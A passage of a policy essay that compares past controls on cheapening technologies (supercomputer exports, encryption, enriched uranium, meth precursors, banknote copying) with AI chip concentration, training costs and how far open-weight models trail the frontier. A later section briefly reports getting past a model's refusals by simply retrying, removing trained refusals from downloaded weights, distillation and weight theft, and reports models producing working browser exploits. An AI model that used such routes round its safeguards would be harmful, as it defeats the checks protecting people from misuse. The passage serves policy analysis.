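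Other quantities can be estimated from market data. The difference in price between smuggled and legal chips shows how much a restriction raises a violator's costs, and changes in the quantity smuggled give some idea of how strongly demand responds to the higher price. Frontier companies' assets limit the fines they could pay. The gain from breaking a rule is harder to estimate, since a company racing its rivals may value a forbidden model at far more than the model's expected revenue.

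The undeterrable share is the hardest quantity to measure, because undeterrable people have every reason to hide. Once many parties can break the rule, the total cost depends on this share only through its logarithm, so a tenfold error changes the cost per party by $23,000 in the example. The share matters much more when few parties can break the rule, because it then determines whether the authorities need to look for undeterrable violators at all. The tolerated number of failures, B, is a political choice, and a government that does not state it cannot say whether its enforcement budget is large enough.

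Over time, what matters most is how fast N grows compared with how fast a falls. If the number of capable parties doubles each year, the cost of detection has to fall by slightly more than half each year just to keep the total cost level. Checking a random sample of chips instead of every chip could cut the cost at large declared sites by far more than that, but only once, and it would not help inspectors find undeclared sites.

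## What happened to earlier controls on cheapening technologies

The economics of law enforcement predicts that a fixed restriction costs more to enforce as more people become able to break it, but not how governments will respond. They can pay for more inspection, loosen the rule, or accept more violations. Governments have already made this choice with controls on powerful computers, encryption, enriched uranium, methamphetamine ingredients, and machines that can copy banknotes. For each, this section covers what got cheaper, where the authorities applied the control, how the enforcement effort changed, and what the outcome was.

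### Powerful computers

From 1949 the United States and its allies jointly limited what their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc, and until the mid-1980s nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed official approval. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US Departments of Commerce and Defense, judged that these controls had worked "beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which an adversary had covertly obtained a powerful Western computer.

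During the 1980s, manufacturers around the world began to sell personal computers by the million, and no government could track each one. Governments narrowed their controls to the fastest machines. American officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required an export licence above a set rating. That limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994 (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

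In 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier held about 50 countries whose weapons programmes or neighbours worried US officials, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. At first, military buyers in those countries faced a lower limit than civilian buyers.

| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
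| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In six years the limit rose 27-fold for civilian buyers and 95-fold for military ones. An ordinary phone now exceeds 190,000 MTOPS.

Officials justified these increases with Goodman and colleagues' "lower bound of controllability", the performance level below which government and industry can't stop computers from spreading at any realistic expense. The bound depends on how many machines manufacturers sell, how small the machines are, how many dealers handle them, and whether buyers can upgrade them without the manufacturer's help. Goodman and colleagues put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

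They also looked for an upper bound, set by the dangerous uses that a control is meant to prevent. They found one group of weapons-research uses starting at around 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations starting at around 10,000. A sensible limit had to lie between the two bounds. If the lower bound rose above the level needed for every dangerous use, no use would be both worth controlling and possible to control. They suspected that most military uses were already possible on uncontrollable machines or would be by 2000. They advised the government to redo the calculation at least once a year.

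In practice, officials set the limits just above the speed of computers that were about to reach the market. *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), lists the processors that makers expected to sell by July 2000. Computers with four and eight of Intel's Pentium chips would reach 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS respectively, just under the new limits of 6,500 and 12,300. A year later, officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available in early 2001.

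### Checking where the computers went

The government's enforcement work shrank at first. It issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). Exporters now had to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military, which in China could be hard to tell without government intelligence. Some misjudged their buyers or didn't try to check them. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally received 17 American machines, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

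Congress then ordered more surveillance, as critics of AI restrictions expect governments to do. A law of November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and required the department to check on each one after delivery. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) reports that officials let 828 of 938 proposed sales proceed without a licence and required licence applications for 101. They approved only 16 of the applications, denied 6, and returned the other 79 to the exporters, which in effect blocked those sales.

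The visits were less successful. Companies exported 390 such machines in the first year, and inspectors checked 104 of them, or 27%. Nearly two-thirds of the unchecked machines were in China, which had refused all visits until June 1998. After that, according to Senate testimony by Johnson (2000), *Challenges and Changes for Controls on Computer Exports*, China required one of its own ministries to carry out any visit and allowed none once a machine had been in the country for six months.

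Inspectors who completed a visit could confirm where a computer stood, but Energy Department officials told GAO that it was easy to hide what the computer was doing. Checking its use would have required experts to go through its internal data, which Johnson called "costly and intrusive".

Congress never funded as many inspections as its law implied. In October 1999 it let the threshold for visits rise along with the threshold for notifications, so each increase also reduced the number of computers to visit. By January 2002 the backlog was still about 700 visits, though some were for computers no longer advanced enough to control.

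If the limit had stayed at 2,000 MTOPS, inspectors would soon have had to visit nearly every new office computer in China, Russia and India, which would have been impossible. Motorola and AMD were already selling single chips above 2,000 MTOPS in 1999, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000. The critics are right that a fixed limit would have required ever more surveillance, but the government raised the limit instead.

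### Whether the limits had to rise

Buyers could also get around the limits by linking many small machines. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licensing limit was 28,000. The rules applied to individual machines, and every component of such a cluster was legal to export. An Indian facility on the US government's list of suspect buyers advertised its own cluster design.

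Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build, because operators had no vendor's software and had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a purpose-built machine. The State Department still argued that clustering had made effective control impossible.

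GAO doubted that the limits had to rise as fast as they did. It criticised the Stanford study for calling computers uncontrollable without giving evidence or estimating the cost of controlling them. The study's estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and that countries such as China could not easily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The government could therefore still restrict supply, but it chose to do so less and less.

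The last increase had the weakest justification. An industry coalition asked for it, and the White House told Congress that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, each server reaching about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) reports that by May only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a server. The old limit of 85,000 MTOPS also cost little to enforce, as the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications in 2001 for machines at or above it.

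Industry's costs probably explain more of the relaxation of computer controls than the government's do. Exporters lose sales while a licence is pending and may lose the customer for good. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the whole export control system, not just the controls on computers, cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. After the Soviet Union collapsed, fewer people thought the controls were worth that cost.

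The controls never fully ended. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured abolishing them, but the 1997 law required him to keep them, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the law. The government had freed most exports of general-purpose processors a few months earlier. It replaced MTOPS with a new measure in 2006, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit again, from 8 to 12.5 trillion weighted operations per second.

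Export controls on computers had come to cover only the most powerful machines, which kept enforcement costs low. But the controls no longer served their original purpose. By 2002, computers at or below the export limit could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's military computing needs, so a foreign army could legally buy nearly all the computing power that the American one used.

### Encryption

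Encryption software got cheaper to write and run over the same years, and the American government tried to restrict its export. Until 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed the same kind of licence to export it as to export weapons. Companies could easily get permission only for weak products, with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number a codebreaker must try.

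The U.S. export rule set a fixed limit on the strength of encryption, while the cost of breaking encryption of that strength fell. In 1997 a Berkeley graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. Foreigners could also get strong encryption from suppliers outside the United States.

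The best-known attempt to enforce the rules was against Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who in 1991 released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies quickly spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating him for exporting munitions without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad, scan and turn back into software.

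The courts then threatened the legal basis of the controls. Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. An appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. Another federal judge had ruled for the government in a similar case. The government changed the rules before the courts reached a final ruling on the question.

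Before the US government relaxed its export controls on encryption, officials tried to expand surveillance. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held a copy of every key. Few people bought it. From late 1996 the government let companies export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to develop systems through which the authorities could recover keys. Businesses and civil liberties groups fought this requirement too. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the authorities.

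This case supports critics of AI restrictions more than the computer controls do. Officials responded to a spreading technology by trying to introduce a system that would have given them access to everybody's conversations. It failed because the public and industry resisted, and a government with fewer constraints might have succeeded.

In 2015, fifteen years after the export restriction on strong encryption ended, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported weak, export-grade encryption. An attacker could trick them into using it, so the restriction was still putting lawful users at risk.

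### Enriched uranium

Most of the cost of making a uranium bomb comes from obtaining the uranium. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and a weapon needs a far higher share. The first large American plants raised that share by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers in enormous buildings with their own power supplies. Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, use about a fiftieth of the electricity for the same enrichment. A centrifuge plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year can fit in an ordinary industrial building and draw tens of kilowatts.

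The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, seal stored material and monitor it with cameras, and measure samples. Their unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

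Enforcement effort at these declared sites has grown far more slowly than the amount of material they hold. From the mid-1980s until 2003, member states held the agency's budget almost flat after inflation while the stock under inspection kept rising. In the 2010s the stock grew by roughly a quarter, while the safeguards budget barely grew in real terms. By the early 2020s the agency was spending about €150 million a year, plus voluntary contributions, to monitor more than 200,000 significant quantities at some 1,300 facilities and other locations, or around €700 a year for each potential bomb's worth of material.

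Monitoring nuclear material costs little because most of it is in used reactor fuel, which stays in place for decades. A seal and a camera can cover a full storage pool for little more than a half-empty one.

But the budget provides much less assurance about sites that a government hides. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme while the agency checked its declared facilities. Countries responded by negotiating an Additional Protocol in 1997, which lets inspectors visit more places and take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. Most countries have since accepted it. Inspection therefore became more intrusive for governments and nuclear companies, but not for private citizens.

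Centrifuges spread despite these efforts. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a contractor in the Dutch enrichment industry, took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan used them to build its bomb, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme soon afterwards. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

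In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Controls on nuclear material are not the only reason, since many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on an American promise to defend them.

The €150 million doesn't cover the whole cost of enforcement either. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Sanctions cut Iran off from much of world trade, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Routine inspection stayed cheap, but dealing with a few determined governments became very expensive. Centrifuges added to that expense because a small plant is easier to hide or put under a mountain.

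### Methamphetamine ingredients

Economists have measured what happened when the authorities closed a chokepoint in methamphetamine production. In the early 1990s, American producers made the drug mainly from ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Recipes were spreading and a small producer needed little equipment, but producers had to buy these chemicals because they were much harder to make than the drug.

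In May 1995 federal agents shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationally. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the consequences in *The War on Drugs* (2009), mostly with data from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half, and use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

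This was an unusually large effect for so little enforcement, but the price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months, as producers found other sources.

The authorities then turned to retail sales of the ingredients. Congress tightened the rules on pseudoephedrine in 1996. A 2006 federal law requires anyone buying a cold medicine that contains it to ask at the counter, show identification and sign a logbook, and limits how much they can buy. The police found about 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories, dump sites and similar scenes in 2004, and about 7,000 in 2007. By 2010 the number had risen to about 15,000. Producers had begun paying groups of people to buy the legal maximum at one pharmacy after another.

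Large Mexican organisations meanwhile took over most of the methamphetamine market. When Mexico banned pseudoephedrine imports in 2008, they switched to a process that doesn't need it, and by the late 2010s most of the methamphetamine American agents seized was more than 90% pure.

Controls on methamphetamine ingredients extended surveillance from a few wholesalers to every American who bought cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine. They reduced the number of dangerous home laboratories for a time but did not keep the drug scarce. They failed partly because producers could substitute another ingredient, and controlling a chokepoint works only while there is no other way to make the product.

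### Banknotes

Colour copiers became good enough in the late 1980s to worry central banks, and by the end of the 1990s a household could buy a scanner and a colour printer for a few hundred dollars. According to the American authorities, the share of counterfeit notes found in the United States that were made with computers and digital printers rose from less than 1% in 1995 to nearly 40% in 2002.

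To deter counterfeiting, the authorities put controls inside copiers and image software. Many banknotes carry a pattern of five small rings, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed in 2002 when a colour copier would not copy a note. A group of central banks also supplies detection software to makers of printers and image editors. Adobe built it into Photoshop in 2003, and the program shows a warning instead of the image when a user opens a scan of a modern banknote.

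The cost of this control hardly depends on how many people own a printer, because engineers design the detector once and each extra copy costs almost nothing. The police don't have to visit anybody, and the device doesn't have to report the attempt.

Counterfeiting has stayed rare. Estimates for the dollar suggest that at most about one in 10,000 notes in circulation is counterfeit. For the euro, the European Central Bank counted 12 to 18 counterfeits per million genuine notes in each year from 2020 to 2024, down from about 50 in 2015. It is impossible to say how much of this is due to detection, because central banks also added holograms and other features that a printer can't reproduce, the police broke up printing gangs, and people used less cash. Detectors in office copiers also don't affect professional counterfeiters who use printing presses.

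A related but more intrusive measure is the pattern of tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to every page, which encodes the printer's serial number and often the date and time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded one maker's pattern in 2005. Most owners did not know about the dots, which can identify a whistleblower as easily as a counterfeiter. They cost almost nothing to add but affect everyone who uses these printers, so a cheap control can still greatly reduce privacy.

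The detector works because central banks design both the notes and the mark that machines detect. A forbidden training run has no such mark, and a developer can disguise its code. A built-in limit on how many chips can work together, an idea Sastry and colleagues discuss, would avoid that problem because it does not depend on identifying what the chips are doing.

### The cases side by side

| Control | What got cheaper | Where the authorities applied it | What happened to enforcement effort | How it ended |
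|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful computers | Computing speed, and linking small machines | Export licences for machines above a limit | Licensing shrank. Congress ordered visits to every machine, but inspectors made about a quarter of them in the first year | The limit rose about a hundredfold in six years and kept rising |
| Encryption | Writing, copying and running strong encryption | Export licences for software | One famous investigation and a failed attempt to get access to keys | The government dropped most of the rules in 2000 |
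| Enriched uranium | Enrichment, through centrifuges | Nuclear material and the equipment to make it | Routine inspection grew slowly. Sanctions and military action were very costly | Still in force, with nine nuclear-armed states |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Small-scale production | Chemical suppliers, then pharmacies | It spread from a few wholesalers to every customer | A large effect that faded within 18 months, then a switch to other ingredients |
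| Banknote copying | Colour scanning and printing | Copiers, printers and software | Close to nothing per machine | Still in force, with few counterfeits |

These five cases can't show how often controls on cheapening technologies fail, because they were chosen for having been written about a lot. Spectacular failures and expensive successes attract more writing than rules that quietly worked. Other choices would change the tally. The treaty that phased out the gases destroying the ozone layer would add a success, partly because chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Copy protection for music would add a failure, since Apple had dropped it from the songs in its online shop by 2009. Nobody knows exactly what would have happened in any of these cases without the control.

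The cases are more useful for showing that it matters whether the controlled thing is in an everyday product. Surveillance of ordinary people grew in the methamphetamine case, where the product was cold medicine, and in the banknote case, where colour printers added the yellow dots. Computers with the controlled level of performance also reached the mass market, but the government stopped controlling them. Uranium never reached the mass market, so the IAEA has not had to inspect homes.

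The supply of AI chips most resembles that of enriched uranium. Very few plants can make either, and a new plant takes years to build and needs specialised equipment that exporting countries also control. Both are physical goods that inspectors can count, and a frontier AI project needs many chips, just as a weapons programme needs a lot of enriched uranium. Chip production is even more concentrated, since one company makes all the most advanced lithography machines.

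Once the chips leave the factory, export controls on them face problems like those that controls on computers faced in the 1990s. Companies sell the chips to thousands of customers, who resell them, rent them out and link them together. The makers earn large revenues from foreign buyers and lobby against limits. Each generation is faster, so a limit defined by speed soon covers products that many lawful customers want. Uranium inspectors, by contrast, deal mostly with a few hundred operators who seldom move their stock.

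The most important difference from uranium is that the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, to a third of its previous level each year by the slowest estimate that Barnett cites. The IAEA has used the figure of 25 kilograms for decades, because better engineering can only do so much to reduce the uranium in a bomb. In the terms that Goodman and colleagues used, the lower bound of controllability rises as powerful chips become common, and the upper bound falls as dangerous uses need fewer of them. For the computers of the 1990s they worried mainly about the lower bound, and that alone made them doubt that the controls would last. A restriction on a fixed AI ability will not last as long as those controls could, unless something also slows the improvement of algorithms. A restriction on frontier training can last longer, because the largest projects keep needing more chips than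 any small buyer can collect.

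## How concentrated AI computing is, and how fast capabilities leave it

A frontier project is easy to monitor only while it needs more chips than a small buyer can collect. How long that lasts depends on who owns the world's AI chips and how soon others match the frontier developers' capabilities. Researchers have estimated both, though with a good deal of guesswork.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the most detailed estimates of who owns AI computing. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world total of about 20 million. The five companies' share was 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch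 AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so ownership has become more concentrated even as AI capabilities have spread.

All of the five except Meta rent compute to others. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud companies, so a government that wanted to know who was using a very large cluster could start by asking its provider.

Epoch estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' reports. The division is uncertain, and even for Google's own chips, which nobody else sells, the estimate ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

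China's share is harder to measure. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. Using customs records to track where chips end up, Epoch also estimated that about 10% of the compute acquired since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. Yam News (2026), citing the customs data, reports that China has a larger share of the world's AI chips by number, about 18%, because it relies on weaker chips. Inspectors in China would therefore have nearly twice as many chips to count per unit of compute as the world average.

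ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which includes smuggled chips and Western cloud services. A colleague added up China's AI workloads and got 2.8 million. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

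### What a frontier run takes

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The largest training run it knows of was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch puts that run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations but labels the number speculative. Developers rarely publish such figures now, and there have probably been larger runs since.

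Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty on superintelligence, estimate that 16 H100s perform about 10²² operations in a week. At that speed, training Grok 4 would have taken 200,000 H100s four weeks. At an illustrative rent of $2 per H100 per hour, that would cost about $270 million. Real runs are slower and more expensive, and the final run is only part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

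The largest sites are also growing faster than the rest. The computing power of the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, while the world's total AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year Epoch measured. One recent record holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion.

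Growth in that total has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes the surge of 2023.

All this makes it easier to enforce restrictions through chips, but training a frontier model takes only a small fraction of the world's computing capacity. Twenty million H100s running nonstop at full speed could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, and Grok 4 took less than a thousandth of that. Even if frontier runs have since grown tenfold, in line with Epoch's trend, one would need under 1%. We therefore can't conclude from the 71% figure that nobody else has enough chips. But a cluster of that size would be hard to hide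 because of the power it needs. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to compute, 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the total, would draw about 300 megawatts.

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper to train

Barnett collects estimates of how much the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, which range from threefold to sixtyfold. Epoch AI's data partly explain this wide range. They pair estimates of training compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

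| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version (open weights) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

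DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with 1/8 of the compute. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, matched Grok 4 after six and a half months with about 1/86 of the compute.

These pairs don't give reliable yearly rates. The first would imply that the compute needed for a given score falls several thousandfold a year, which is not credible. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 a month later with an eighth of its compute, so either Grok 4 used more compute than its score required or Epoch's estimate for it is too high. Kimi K2.5 used an 11th of GPT-5's compute and scored slightly lower. The compute figures for both GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the scores are uncertain by several points. The later models may also have been trained on the earlier models' outputs, in which case part of the drop in compute came from copying.

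For a regulator, though, it hardly matters whether a follower caught up by cleverness or by copying. Grok 4's training took fifty times the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, while Kimi K2.5's fell below that threshold. At the same $2 an hour and full speed, Kimi K2.5's final run would have cost about $3 million, or perhaps $10 million at a realistic speed. A few thousand companies could pay that, though it leaves out failed experiments, data and salaries, which could easily cost more than the run itself.

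### How fast it gets cheaper to run

Epoch estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The range is so wide that a regulator can infer little from the average about any particular dangerous ability. Prices may also understate the cost of running a model, because a company may sell below cost to win customers. A low price per word doesn't make a model cheap to use if it needs ten times as many words to finish a job.

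The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids the last problem by comparing the price of whole tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, which cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

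Epoch's researchers tried a more realistic task in October 2026. Developers of the web browser Firefox publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update, and an attacker can study a fix to find the hole it closes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. At that price, cost is no longer a useful limit on who can carry out the attack.

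### How many months open models trail

The closest available measure of Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open model that matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a score on one index and the release of an open model's weights that scored as high. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because nobody had released a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out.

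The US government ordered Fable 5 offline in June, three days after its release. Within 148 days of that release, anyone could download a model that scored higher on Raschka's index, and a letter to Anthropic could not restrict access to that model.

Other methods give similar or slightly longer lags. Epoch's index shows open models an average of four months behind since January 2026, up from about three in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the longest tasks models can finish, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The consultancy SemiAnalysis chose separate tests for each period of AI development, reasoning that developers saturate old tests. Its study, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning models and 4.8 to 6 months to match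 the first reliable agents. It concludes that the catch-up time halves with each period, but there have been only three periods, and the researchers chose the tests and the models to compare.

One bias in these figures is that developers can train on material that resembles public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 tests, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Cloutier and colleagues similarly report that Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their tests, but that they still preferred to work with Fable. So Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restriction gains a few months at most looks about right on public tests and somewhat too pessimistic on private ones.

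The other bias is that the lags above are measured from release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Cloutier and colleagues guess that Anthropic's Mythos was ready about 114 days before Fable came out. The full time between a frontier company having an ability and everyone having it is therefore longer than any of these lags, and a rule on training applies months earlier than a rule on release.

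### The lag in hacking ability

General scores may be a poor guide to a particular dangerous skill, so AISI tested hacking directly. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

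Epoch's index of hacking ability put GLM-5.3, the best open model in October 2026, 6 to 7 months behind. That is at the long end of AISI's range, so it's not clear that the gap is still closing. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. Its researchers also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, which probably makes those models look a little weaker than they are. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

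Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still gained 48 points in one generation, presumably because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at hacking.

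Filtering training data costs little to enforce because one developer does it once and nobody has to monitor users. But it reversed only about a sixth of the gain, and anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune the model on the material Moonshot left out.

### Ways to get an ability without paying for it

AISI worries more about open weights than about cheap training because a release can't be undone. Users can often remove the refusals that a developer trained into a model, but AISI didn't need to do this with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. When the model occasionally refused a task, AISI got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

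Distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, is the next cheapest route. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of service, but it is a common technique and not illegal in itself. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official quoted by Reuters (2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*) says Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

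If followers catch up mainly through distillation, a few American companies could slow them by screening their own customers, though they would have to tell a distiller from an ordinary heavy user, and a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts. Screening would achieve little if followers catch up mainly through better algorithms. How much followers rely on distillation also matters for Hendrycks's proposed pause, which would let companies keep selling their existing models. Followers could keep distilling those models until they caught up with the paused frontier, but would then have no stronger model to copy.

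Stealing a model's weights eliminates the lag. The weights of a leading downloadable model take up about a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit a second could transfer in a little over two hours. Nobody can measure how often this happens, because the original stays in place and a careful thief doesn't disclose the copy. But only a few developers and their cloud hosts have to protect the weights, so the cost of protection doesn't grow much as the technology spreads.

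### What runs at home

A model that people can download may still be too large to run on their own computers. The venture investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, these would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 44 of the best gaming graphics cards, which would cost over $100,000. A company can buy or rent that hardware, but a hobbyist is unlikely to own it.

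In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared models of up to about 30 billion parameters with the closed models that first reached the same scores on four measures. For example, a model that the Korean company LG released in July 2025 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions, just short of the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the practical lag may be longer. The estimate is also more than a year old. The largest open models have grown much larger since then, while the memory of home machines has not, so I would not assume the lag is still the same.

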